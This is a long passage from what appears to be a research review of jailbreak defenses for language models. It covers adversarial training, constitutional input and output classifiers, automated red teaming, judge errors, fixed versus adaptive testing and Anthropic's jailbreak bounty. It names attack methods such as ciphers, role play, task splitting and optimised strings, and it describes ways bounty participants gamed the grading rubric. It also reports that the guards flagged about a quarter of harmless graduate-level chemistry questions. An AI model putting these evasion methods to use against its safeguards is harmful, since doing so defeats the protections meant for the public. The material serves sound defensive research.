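Training on attacks stopped the published jailbreaks and PAIR from working. Wang and colleagues find this unsurprising because PAIR's attacks resemble the ones in the training data. The hand-written question still worked on all three versions. Only the version with the largest share of attacks in its training data withstood the computer-optimised strings, but it failed on the hand-written question in six of ten tries. The version with the smallest share failed in one of ten. Ten tries are too few to conclude that more attack data made the model worse.

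Wang and colleagues write in the main text that the training attacks included bomb-making, but in the appendix they write that it was excluded. If the appendix is right, the models had to extend their new refusals to a subject missing from that training, which makes the failure easier to understand. The failure would still be a problem for any developer who hopes that training on some forbidden subjects will cover the rest.

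Sharma and colleagues also found, in early experiments for which they published no figures, that this kind of training did not reliably carry over from text to code. They add that models trained this way remain vulnerable to universal jailbreaks, including prompts with many planted examples of bad behaviour. These limits led them to try separate classifiers. *AutoRed* (2025) suggests that models are particularly weak in code because safety training contains too little of it.

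### A better classifier and its one failure

Each of the five existing classifiers failed against at least one attack. The one based on GPT-4o recognised the hand-written question almost perfectly but failed completely against text meant to mislead it, possibly because a more capable model follows planted instructions more readily.

Wang and colleagues built a transcript classifier, a kind of exchange classifier, to deal with this. A program first reformats the conversation so that nothing in it can pass for an instruction to the classifier. GPT-4o then fills in a checklist, and the program blocks the answer if any item is positive or the checklist is in the wrong format. As a safety margin, the classifier flags help with even single steps of bomb-making. A classifier that flagged only full instructions had missed the hand-written question.

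The new classifier withstood four of the five kinds of attack while refusing 0.12% of harmless requests, but two of those four results are weaker than they look. Participants in an open challenge found six working attacks in over 3,000 attempts, and Wang and colleagues used them to improve the classifier. One was a version of the hand-written question, so that question was no longer a held-out attack. To save money, the researchers tested the computer-optimised strings only on a cheaper version built on GPT-3.5.

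The failure came on the easiest test, where one of the 321 published jailbreaks consistently got past the new classifier, although all five existing classifiers had stopped it. The score of 100% overstates the failure, because this classifier answers only yes or no, with no cutoff to lower, so the only setting that stops the attack is refusing everything. Still, the classifier missed an old attack even though it had withstood thousands of newly generated ones. Wang and colleagues blame the limits of writing a classifier's instructions by hand and suggest fine-tuning it, which would again mean training on known attacks.

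### Leaving out a whole family of attacks

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) systematically tests on attack families left out of training, which none of the experiments above does. It studies probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The researchers took the ten most successful attack methods in their collection and left out each in turn, training on the other nine. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically under 70% and often worse than guessing.

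Results are much better on a related problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to make a system reveal its developer's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the missing family and flagged none of the roughly 1,000 harmless prompts in each test. However, all four families have the same aim, which a detector can probably learn to recognise, while jailbreaks can be used to request almost anything.

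The difficulty of such a test depends on what counts as a family. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, uses a public collection of twelve families, three of which apply the same persuasion technique with different models writing the prompts. Training on two of these three and testing on the third would be easy. In another family, every released prompt made the same underlying request, so the researchers built a new set with 850 different requests. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts attacks by the mechanism that gets past the safeguard, with rules that assign each attack to one place in a hierarchy. It covers at least one type of attack from each of eight categories and keeps the specific attacks secret, which should make it harder to train on the test. Leaving out one of those eight categories would be a much better test of performance on unseen jailbreaks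 than leaving out one published method.

### Training attacker and defender together

More recent work repeats the loop many times. *MAGIC* (2026) alternates between training the defender against a fixed attacker and training the attacker against a fixed defender. Half of the requests are harmless, so the defender cannot do well by refusing everything. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also uses separate attacker and defender models, whose goals are not exactly opposed because the defender has to be useful as well as safe.

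In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have one model play both attacker and defender, while a reward model determines which side won. The largest safety improvement they report across 14 benchmarks is 95%, in tests on Llama and Qwen models.

They also offer a theoretical guarantee that the defender will answer every prompt safely if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer that the defender could have avoided, the attacker could gain by using that prompt, or the defender could gain by answering it safely. The argument is sound for the idealised game, but "safely" means whatever the reward model accepts. In practice, training can also stop improving merely because the attacker never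 generates the prompt that would work, so a lack of further improvement doesn't show that training has reached an equilibrium.

Studies disagree on whether joint training keeps attacks varied. Liu and colleagues measured a 17.8% gain in diversity. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that diversity fell as attacker and defender trained together; *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) set out to reproduce their work. Repetitive attacks give the defender fewer kinds of failure to learn from. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) had already observed attackers moving to topics where they succeeded more easily. *Active Attacks* (2025) tries to use this tendency by retraining the target after each round on the weaknesses already found, so that the attacker has to look for new ones.

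Google DeepMind has applied a similar approach to Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers automated red teaming, fine-tuning on adversarial examples, and tests with both fixed and adaptive attacks. Indirect prompt injections are instructions hidden in material the model reads on a user's behalf. They are a different problem from jailbreaks, but for both it makes sense to test with fixed attacks first and adaptive ones afterwards.

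### What the generator and judge cannot recognise

An automated search can find only attacks that its generator can write and its judge can recognise. In *Rainbow Teaming*, the researchers chose ten attack styles and wrote examples of each for the generator. The search can find new wordings and combinations within those styles, but it has no category for attacks in any other style. Perez and colleagues gave their generator more freedom, but it still wrote more often about subjects common in its training data. They generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to reach rarer subjects.

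Developers have an advantage over most outsiders because they can use the target itself as the generator. Perez and colleagues expect the generator and target to share many blind spots and fixations. For example, Gopher wrote a question about a specific organisation whose email address the chatbot had memorised. But a model is less likely to generate an attack that depends on something it does not recognise as harmful, as the hand-written question on bomb-making apparently did.

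People find attacks less efficiently than automated methods do. *AutoRed* found that human-written prompts generally succeeded less than 10% of the time, well below automated ones. In the challenge that Wang and colleagues ran, about 0.2% of human attempts succeeded. Yet the six that succeeded exposed a weakness that thousands of automated attempts had missed, so success rates are a poor guide to which source of attacks is worth paying for.

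Errors by the judge are worse in a search than in an ordinary test, because the search selects for them. If a judge mistakenly scores some harmless answers as harmful, the search keeps the prompts that draw such answers and produces more like them. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a polite and harmless reply about a cat received a toxicity score of 0.987 out of 1.

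Even a fairly accurate judge produces many false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose the classifier used by Perez and colleagues wrongly flagged 1% of inoffensive replies. Over half a million questions, that would produce nearly 5,000 false alarms, about a quarter of the 18,444 replies it flagged. Training a model to refuse the questions that led to those false alarms would teach it to refuse harmless questions.

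*JailMeter* (2026) tested common judges on labelled answers. About 47% of the answers that HarmBench's judge counted as successful attacks were not successful, and it missed 19% of the real successes. Judges disagree partly because they define success differently, so one may reject an answer that another accepts (*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, 2026). When Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search on 100 specific harmful requests, Llama Guard counted 66 working jailbreaks among 1,000 prompts, while the benchmark's own classifier counted eight.

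A person can check false alarms, but a harmful answer that the judge misses is left out of the search results, the training data and the reported success rate. Perez and colleagues note that a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they ran PAIR against existing classifiers. They needed a second classifier to catch harmful answers that the first had missed, so an answer that both missed would have gone unrecorded. For attacks on their own classifier, they used the existing classifiers and a count of suspicious words as the second check, then read the doubtful cases themselves.

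### What diversity scores measure

Researchers usually report diversity as a number. One common measure counts the short word sequences that prompts share, and another measures the distance between the prompts' embeddings. Both are good at detecting the kind of collapse that Perez and colleagues found, in which most prompts are near copies of each other.

Neither measures coverage, because two prompts can use the same technique without sharing any wording. The embedding distance between two attacks also depends heavily on what they ask for, as *CoFiBreak* (2026) points out. A search that applied one technique to fifty forbidden topics could therefore get a high diversity score while filling only one row of the grid of techniques and topics. Most of the additional prompts would be redundant for a safeguard that has already learned that technique.

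Rewarding diversity during the search has produced mixed results. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that even with explicit rewards for novelty, earlier methods either kept producing the same few attacks or became ineffective. They instead trained the attacker to generate prompts with probability proportional to their reward, so that it finds many kinds of successful prompt rather than just the best one. Models trained on these attacks also resisted attacks from other reinforcement learning methods. This is evidence that varied training data improves a fix, although a different search method may not produce a different kind of attack.

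*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a similar benefit for the attacker. Rewarding the attacker for producing attacks that differed from reference attacks slightly lowered its success on the kinds of task it had trained on but raised its success on other kinds. With some settings, however, the reward made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

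Sorting successful attacks by technique would be more informative than either kind of score. *Rainbow Teaming* does this from the start with its grid, but only for the ten styles it lists.

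## Classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules

Proliferation and automated red teaming both start from attacks, so the training data covers only the techniques and topics those attacks use. Sharma and colleagues instead started from the content they wanted to block. They wrote a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden content, and used it to generate training data for an input classifier and an output classifier. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new data.

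### Writing the rules

The constitution for the guard against chemical weapons is public. The half on harmful content is short and covers help with acquiring, producing, formulating or delivering the substances most strictly controlled under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and help with getting around the controls on buying them.

The list of harmless content is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as baking, fireworks and water purification, and everyday requests unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening advice. It also includes phishing, counterfeiting and insider trading, because this guard covers only chemical weapons. These entries train the classifiers not to flag fraud, which Claude's own refusal training still covers.

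Several harmless rules share vocabulary with the harmful ones, so a classifier trained on both has to learn more than a list of suspicious words. The harmful rules mention purification, scaling up production and release systems, which also come up in harmless rules about purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for a computer program.

Later projects pair each harmful example with a similar harmless one. *Poly-Guard* (2025) uses models with little safety training to write examples that violate a specific rule, and matches them with safe examples that touch on the same sensitive concepts without breaking it. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) uses 74 open models to generate pairs of risky and harmless examples with similar wording. Using many models should make the examples more varied, since each model tends to write differently.

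### Generating and disguising the examples

A helpful-only model writes requests for every category in the constitution, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. An ordinary model would refuse much of this work. Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or go off topic, so another model filters out the refusals. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering crucial. Without it, some polite refusals would be labeled "harmful", and the output classifier would learn to block them.

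Each example takes its label from the rule used to generate it, so nobody has to label the data by hand, but a generator that misapplies a rule will produce wrong labels. *BARRED* (2026), which generates training data for companies' own policies, has several models debate whether each example's label is correct. It also divides each policy's subject into dimensions so that the examples don't cluster around a few obvious cases. In its tests, both steps were essential to the quality of the data. Classifiers with 3 billion parameters, trained on this data, matched or beat much larger models on four tasks, so generating data from rules seems useful well beyond weapons.

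The next step is to disguise the examples with translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and to vary the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). These changes preserve each example's meaning, so its label stays the same. In the grid of techniques and topics, the rules determine the topics (columns) and the transformations determine the techniques (rows).

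The harmless examples are also transformed, as in Sangfor's system, so the classifiers are trained on innocent requests that have been translated or framed as role play.

Codes are an exception. Sharma and colleagues train the input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication, or to get an answer that makes sense only alongside the prompt. They instruct it to flag a conversation that teaches the model a cipher, even if the message itself is innocent. This should cover many ciphers the developer has never seen, but it may also block someone who wants help with a puzzle in code.

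### Adding automated red teaming

The pipeline can also include attacks from automated red teaming. A model outlines an attack conversation in stages and then fills in each stage, which produces longer and more complicated attacks than writing the conversation in one step. The attacks that work become examples for the next attempts.

At first, many of the apparently successful attacks drew harmful text that did not answer the forbidden question. Training on these attacks made the classifiers worse at catching real jailbreaks, and training on every apparent success made the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues kept an attack only if its answer overlapped sufficiently with the one a helpful-only model gave to the same question asked directly. To balance these attacks, they added about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as how the law treats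 chemical weapons. Together, the two sets generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

It is unclear how much automated red teaming helped. The classifiers in their bounty programme included data from it, which they found improved performance. They left this data out of the classifiers for their main automated test because, in preliminary experiments, the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and made the data noisier. That test's results therefore come from the rules and the transformations, not from attacks found by automated search.

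### Scoring an answer as the model writes it

The input classifier is a fine-tuned language model that classifies a prompt by predicting the next word after a description of the task. Classifying outputs is harder because chat services show an answer while the model is still generating it. Holding back the answer until it is complete would delay every response, and checking it after the user has seen it would be too late.

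The output classifier therefore produces a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. If the score passes the cutoff, the system stops the answer. Sharma and colleagues train the classifier to minimise this loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are:

L = λ · L_text + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ), summed over k = 1, 2, …, T

T is the number of tokens in the answer. The label y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₖ is the estimated probability, after k tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for a wrong estimate. For a harmful answer it equals −ln pₖ, so an estimate of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives about 2.3. For a harmless answer it equals −ln(1 − pₖ). L_text, weighted by λ, is the usual loss for predicting text, and it limits changes to the underlying language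 model.

The loss adds up the penalties at every token, so a classifier that detects a harmful answer in its first sentence has a lower loss than one that detects it only at the end. A high score in the middle of a harmless answer also raises the loss, as it should, because that score would have stopped the answer.

A lower score later cannot restart an answer the system has stopped, so the highest score so far determines whether the answer continues. Training on that score from the beginning is unstable because only the highest-scoring token contributes to learning. Sharma and colleagues start with the score at each token and gradually replace it with the highest score so far, completing the change three quarters of the way through training.

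Training labels every token in a harmful answer "harmful", even those in an innocent opening paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, a standard cross-entropy loss pushes the estimate towards 0.5 throughout that paragraph, although nothing in it deserves blocking. Their later system puts more weight on the tokens where the classifier is most confident of harm.

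Output classifiers were also somewhat less accurate when they scored every token than when they gave a verdict in words, as the input classifier does. Sharma and colleagues accepted the loss because scoring every token makes streaming much simpler.

### Why read the answer?

An attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain the forbidden information. A classifier that checks the answer may therefore catch an attack even if it wasn't trained on that technique.

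Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, show this advantage with a deliberately trivial rule, that a model must never write the word "purple". They fine-tuned three small open models to avoid the word, using thousands of questions that would normally bring it up. The models avoided it on 91% to 100% of ordinary test questions, but at most 3.5% of the time when the researchers added computer-optimised strings of characters to the questions. A program that blocks any answer containing "purple" enforces the rule perfectly, whatever the prompt.

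Kim and colleagues separate the definition of forbidden content from its enforcement. Filtering the output solves enforcement, but the filter is only as good as the definition. When the forbidden content is the word "purple", the definition is exact and the filter can search for the word. No one can write an exact test for dangerous help with chemistry, so the output classifier has to learn a definition from examples generated from the constitution, and it will make mistakes that a word search cannot.

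Attackers can also disguise the answer by asking the model to reply in a code or to replace telling words with innocent ones. A classifier that sees only the reply may then find nothing wrong, so the input classifier has to block coded communication even when it cannot tell what the code will hide. The output classifier covers attacks that disguise the request but leave the answer plain, and an attack has to get past both classifiers to succeed.

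### The automated test

For their main test, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose ten questions about chemical weapons, and Anthropic says there were 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts.

They built the prompts by combining simpler transformations, a method taken from *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024). *h4rm3l* represents a jailbreak as a short program that changes a text in several steps. Doumbouya and colleagues had argued that fixed collections of prompts miss both variants of known attacks and new combinations of them. The transformations in the test included ciphers, translations and rewording, as well as techniques from published jailbreaks and from Anthropic's own attacks on prototypes.

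Some combinations garble the question so badly that no model could answer it. Including them would have made any safeguard look good, so Sharma and colleagues removed prompts that did not get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They also removed prompts whose answers strayed too far from the original question. This makes the baseline much more useful than the one from their bounty sample, where most prompts failed even on a helpful-only model.

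| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | With both classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic jailbreak attempts blocked | 14% | About 95% |
| Attempts that obtained forbidden content | 86% | 4.4% |

The classifiers therefore stopped about 19 of every 20 attacks that would have worked on Claude alone. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions, so none counted as a universal jailbreak by that standard.

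The answers were also mostly harmless up to the point where the classifier stopped them. In a separate check of 10,000 complete answers, the system blocked 96.7% of the attempts. Sharma and colleagues then took each answer that the output classifier had caught and truncated it at the token where the classifier's score first passed the cutoff. Another model judged 117 of the truncated answers harmful, or about 1.2% of all attempts. Together with the 3.3% that the system never blocked, that makes about 4.5%. Late blocking is a modest part of the problem, but a test that scored only complete answers would have missed it.

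Sharma and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Haiku classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they prompted rather than trained to act as a classifier. They told Sonnet what to look for and had it classify directly, with step-by-step reasoning, or with 32 examples from the training data. All three versions stopped fewer attacks than the Haiku classifiers, refused more harmless requests and cost more to run. Adding more examples to the instructions generally helped, but the classifier has to process them with every request, so this soon becomes impractical. The smaller Haiku model's advantage must therefore come largely from training on the generated data.

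The 95% looks slightly better than it should, partly because Sharma and colleagues chose their cutoffs on the same jailbreak data they used to report results. They picked the cutoffs that blocked the most attacks within set limits on refusals, and should have tested them on a separate set of attacks. With only two cutoffs and thousands of prompts, however, the effect is probably small. The narrow range of content is a bigger problem. The 10,000 prompts are disguised versions of only ten questions, roughly 1,000 per question, so the test covers many techniques but very little of what the constitution forbids.

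### Refusals and running costs

Before choosing the cutoffs, Sharma and colleagues set limits on wrongful refusals. On WildChat, the refusal rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points for longer conversations and could be at most 5% for single messages. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, it could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

On real traffic the classifiers stayed well within such limits, but refusals rose steeply as questions became more technical.

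| Harmless material | Effect of the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat | Blocked 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | Flagged 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | Flagged 26% |

The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. The GPQA result matters more to researchers, because a guard that flags a quarter of advanced chemistry questions would be nearly useless to a working chemist.

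Sharma and colleagues blame the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry, and report that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions than smaller ones that stopped attacks equally well. If this is right, the problem should shrink as models improve. But a larger classifier costs more to run, and the team had switched to the small Haiku model partly to save money.

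The two classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Nearly all of the increase comes from reading prompts. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average prompt, including the earlier conversation, had about 19,300 tokens, and the average answer had about 600. The input classifier reads only the prompt and the output classifier reads only the answer, so the output classifier reads about 3% of the tokens. Because the two classifiers are the same size, the output classifier adds little to the cost, even though it can catch a wide range of techniques.

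### Attacks built from unseen transformations

Sharma and colleagues call the whole test set held-out because the classifiers had not trained on its prompts. But many of those prompts use transformations that also appear in the training data. Blocking them is like catching new examples of a known technique, which is the easiest of the three tests of coverage.

They therefore built a separate subset of 5,681 attempts using only jailbreak techniques and text transformations absent from training augmentation. Some are new jailbreaks, and others target systems with classifiers. This subset is a much better test of whether the guard can stop attacks different from those used in training augmentation.

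The 95% does not describe this subset. Sharma and colleagues gave no overall blocking rate for the guarded system on it, only curves showing how many attacks the input and output classifiers each caught as the size of the model or the training data varied. In those curves, input classifiers generalized less well to the unseen transformations, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Output classifiers did better on this subset, even though it was supposed to be harder.

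Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the transformations change the prompt, which the output classifier does not receive. An unfamiliar prompt can still lead to a familiar answer, so the subset is out of distribution for the input classifier but not necessarily for the output classifier. Second, the unfamiliar attacks were more likely to impair the model's ability to give a sensible answer. The researchers suspect that these poorer answers look more suspicious and are easier to detect.

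The first explanation supports checking the model's answer, but the second is less reassuring. If the output classifier did well partly because the attacks made the model less capable, it may do worse against an unfamiliar attack that leaves the answer fluent and accurate, which is the kind a serious attacker would want. Sharma and colleagues did not publish separate results for the two kinds of attack, so we can't tell from their data how much of the improvement each explanation accounts for.

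### Where the coverage comes from

Sharma and colleagues changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. They measured the share of attacks each classifier caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, so a classifier could not improve its score just by blocking more of everything.

The researchers trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones consistently caught more attacks. This fits Wei and colleagues' warning about filters weaker than the model they protect.

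More training data also helped substantially, but the experiment doesn't separate quantity from variety, since a larger sample contains both more examples and more kinds of example. Kim and colleagues found that training on more ordinary questions did not protect their models from optimised strings. So the classifiers' gains may depend on the disguised examples in the data, and a developer who generated ten times as many plain requests might see much less improvement.

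Sharma and colleagues tested variety most directly by changing how many transformations they applied, using a quarter of the full training data. Classifiers generally caught more attacks when training included more transformations. This suggests that each technique in the training data helps the classifier catch some techniques outside it, at least when the data includes many techniques. But the improvement was uneven, and the test attacks came from the same team that designed the training transformations.

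Including examples generated from the harmless rules improved robustness by over 40%, even though every version of the classifiers also trained on a fixed collection of harmless conversations. Harmless examples affect security as well as refusals because they determine how low the developer can set the cutoff.

Suppose a developer accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations. If a classifier scores at least 99% of them below 0.3, the developer can set the cutoff at 0.3. A classifier that is worse at recognizing harmless chemistry might score more than 1% of them around 0.7. The developer then has to raise the cutoff to perhaps 0.8, and every attack that scores between 0.3 and 0.8 gets through, even if both classifiers give attacks the same scores.

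Several groups of rules contributed to the improvement, since removing any one of ordinary chemistry, harmless requests outside chemistry, or harmful requests outside chemistry made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. Preliminary experiments also suggested that a developer can reduce false alarms by finding topics that a classifier wrongly blocks, adding them to the harmless rules and retraining it. By the same reasoning as above, this could let the developer lower the cutoff and stop more attacks.

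Sharma and colleagues got the best classifiers when they started from a model trained only to predict text. Starting from a model with safety training gave worse results, probably because that training had already shaped what the model classified as harmful. For example, it might treat all discussion of explosives as dangerous, while the constitution restricts only chemical weapons.

None of these experiments left out a rule about harmful content. A useful test would remove one forbidden category from the constitution, retrain the classifiers and check whether they still blocked content in that category. Without such a test, the experiments show how disguised examples improve coverage of techniques but provide little evidence about forbidden content that a constitution omits by mistake.

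### Can a fixed test measure robustness?

A fixed test set can overstate how well a safeguard resists adaptive attackers, because the prompts do not change when the defense does. For example, after optimised strings had defeated their fine-tuned models, Kim and colleagues trained the models on ten such strings and tested them on ten new ones. The models avoided the word "purple" every time, a perfect result by the usual standard for held-out attacks.

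The researchers then optimised new strings against the retrained models. Against these, the three models avoided the word only 8.7%, 7.7% and 0% of the time. The first test used strings optimised against the old models, so it had the same weakness as the held-out test of *Rainbow Teaming*.

The training did make the search harder. For one model, the length of a successful string grew from 100 to 300 tokens, and finding it took 2,300 steps instead of 500. The researchers could inspect the models' weights, which someone attacking Claude through its chat interface cannot do, so their result is a poor estimate of how quickly the classifiers would fail. But it shows that a defense can score perfectly on unseen attacks and still barely resist an adaptive attacker.

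Later work on jailbreaks and prompt injections supports the objection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that a defense tested only on static benchmarks should not be called robust. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded considerably more often than static ones against existing defenses. Timm and colleagues say that static attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models, so passing their own standard shows only minimal resilience.

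The objection applies to the 95% result. Sharma and colleagues included some attacks designed to get past classifiers, which makes their test harder than a collection of old jailbreaks. But they describe filtering prompts by whether the prompts worked on a helpful-only model, and they don't describe an automated search for prompts that worked on the guarded model.

They could have run such a search with *h4rm3l*, the method they borrowed to build the prompts. In *h4rm3l*, a language model proposes 20 new combinations at a time, a program tries each on five harmful requests, and the more successful combinations become examples for later proposals. Against Claude 3 Sonnet, the search took more than 60 rounds to find 20 attacks with an average success rate above 80%. Doumbouya and colleagues also found that the most effective attacks on one model were rarely as effective on others. A test set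 selected for success on an unguarded model could therefore miss the attacks that work best on a guarded one.

Participants in the bounty programme had attacked an earlier version of the classifiers and could adapt their attacks. But that version used a different constitution and refused far more harmless traffic, so the bounty results can't show how well the later classifiers withstand adaptive attacks. The automated results are good evidence that one classifier is better than another on the same attacks, and the experiments on size, data and transformations use them for that comparison. They are much weaker evidence of how long the system would hold out against a determined person.

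### Monitoring and repair

Sharma and colleagues largely accept this limit. They expect continued testing to uncover vulnerabilities, and they recommend using the classifiers alongside monitoring for new jailbreaks and rapid response once someone finds one. The 95% is still no better as a measure of robustness, but with these added defenses the classifiers don't have to stop every attack. They need only make a good jailbreak slow and difficult enough to find that the developer has a reasonable chance of noticing it in time.

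According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the classifiers that monitor conversations afterwards can be slower and more powerful than those that block in real time, so they can catch jailbreaks that the faster ones missed. The company says that adjusting a classifier to fix a vulnerability can often take one to ten days, while a fundamental weakness may need new defenses that take weeks or months to build. It chooses a response based partly on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works and how much a fix would affect legitimate users.

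According to the report, production classifiers may be weaker than the ones in Anthropic's earlier tests with human attackers, because the company deploys smaller classifiers and aims for fewer false alarms. The company also expected jailbreakers to adapt, because classifier guards were not yet standard in 2025 and few attackers had practised on them.

Anthropic says it can quickly adapt the constitution to cover new attacks. This is easiest when attackers find a dangerous subject that the constitution doesn't cover, because the developer can add an entry and generate examples with every existing transformation. A new attack technique is harder to address, since adding a subject doesn't teach the classifier to recognise an unfamiliar technique. The developer has to write a new transformation or collect examples of the attack, which makes the process much like proliferation.

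Retraining can also leave a classifier especially vulnerable to one jailbreak technique, even if it stops more attacks on average. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests for each type of jailbreak after an update.

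## The invited bounty on the prototype classifiers

A fixed set of prompts can't show how well a guard resists people who keep changing their attack, so Anthropic paid people to attack one. Its August 2024 invitation, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of a safeguard the company had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company at the time had a formal process for paying outside researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's outputs.

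A prototype pair of input and output classifiers, trained partly on examples generated from written rules, protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic ran the bounty programme with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who report security flaws.

### The attackers and their task

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, nearly all of them from a pool of 800 applicants. Claude 3 Opus graded the applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and those with the highest scores got in. Most had tried jailbreaking before, and some hunted bugs full-time. The researchers estimate that 183 of those invited, fewer than half, were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks.

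Participants had two months to find a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the guard was built and could use any technique. They tried conversations that built up gradually, role play, encodings, text inside images and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, and some used other language models to help write attacks.

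Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for filling in surveys about time spent.

Nobody had recorded working hours directly, so Sharma and colleagues estimated them from activity logs and surveys. They divided each user's log into periods of equal length and counted the periods with at least one query, choosing the length that best matched the hours reported by 69 participants. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the usually quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of the range.

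The interval is wide because a standard 90% interval would have been much too narrow. When the researchers repeatedly fitted the method to 45 of the survey responses and used it to predict the total for the other 24, the interval had to cover almost the entire range of resampled estimates to contain the true total 90% of the time. The interval still relies on self-reported hours, which people may exaggerate.

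By the mean estimate, each active participant spent about 26 hours on the task, and the programme paid about $20 per hour of work. That is a lot of attention for a research prototype, but someone planning a serious attack could easily spend longer.

### Grading answers against an unguarded model

A jailbroken model can give an answer that is on topic but too vague to use. Sharma and colleagues measured detail by comparing each answer with those of a helpful-only model, using a rubric for each question.

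To build a rubric, the researchers asked the helpful-only model the forbidden question directly and collected five answers. Another language model listed the key information in each answer by topic, then combined the five lists into one. A typical answer contained 8 to 18 topics. The helpful-only model's own answers usually covered about two thirds of the combined rubric, because no single answer mentioned everything.

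A grading model then counted how many topics a participant's answer covered. If the answer was in code or another language, the system first tried to turn it into plain English. To pass, an answer had to cover at least half the helpful-only model's average number of topics, rounded up. One question had 12 topics in its rubric, and an answer needed five to pass. The researchers also reported results at a stricter threshold, which required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gave.

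Only the half-detail threshold affected payment, so participants had no financial reason to improve an answer once it passed. The results at the stricter threshold are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. However, for most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and resubmit once. Real attackers don't get this feedback, and a non-expert would struggle to judge the answers alone.

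### How close the participants came

Participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions at half detail, so by the programme's standard nobody found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues excluded 28 reports from their detailed analysis because they were invalid, covered the wrong subject or had been replaced by a resubmission.

Nine reports contained answers to seven to nine of the ten questions at half detail. At the stricter threshold, no report contained answers to more than five. Because attackers can combine jailbreaks, the researchers also pooled each participant's reports and counted a question as answered if any one of those reports contained an answer. The best participant then had answers to six of the ten questions at the stricter threshold.

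The bounty's requirement to answer all ten questions is stricter than Sharma and colleagues' definition of a universal jailbreak, which is one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a domain. Nine out of ten could reasonably count. Eight would exceed the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues later used, although their grading was different. The bounty is therefore good evidence that nobody found a method that worked on all the questions, but weaker evidence that nobody found one that worked on most of them.

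The choice of questions also affected the outcome. Only four reports answered the hardest question at half detail, while over 30 answered the easiest, so at most four could have answered all ten. With an easier set of questions, the same attacks might have included a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that malicious actors would need answered. This makes sense, because a very hard question about something an attacker doesn't need would make the guard look stronger without making anyone safer.

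### Attacks on the grading

The best reports mostly exploited the rubric. Sharma and colleagues describe two main strategies. Some participants replaced a harmful question with a more innocent one on a related subject, so that the answer would share technical terms with the rubric. Others got very long answers, which were more likely to mention enough topics by chance.

These answers could score surprisingly well. One covered eight of the 12 topics in its rubric without naming the forbidden substance, while a helpful-only model's answer to the same question covered ten. The researchers read the high-scoring reports themselves and found that many answers lacked the context needed to use them for harm.

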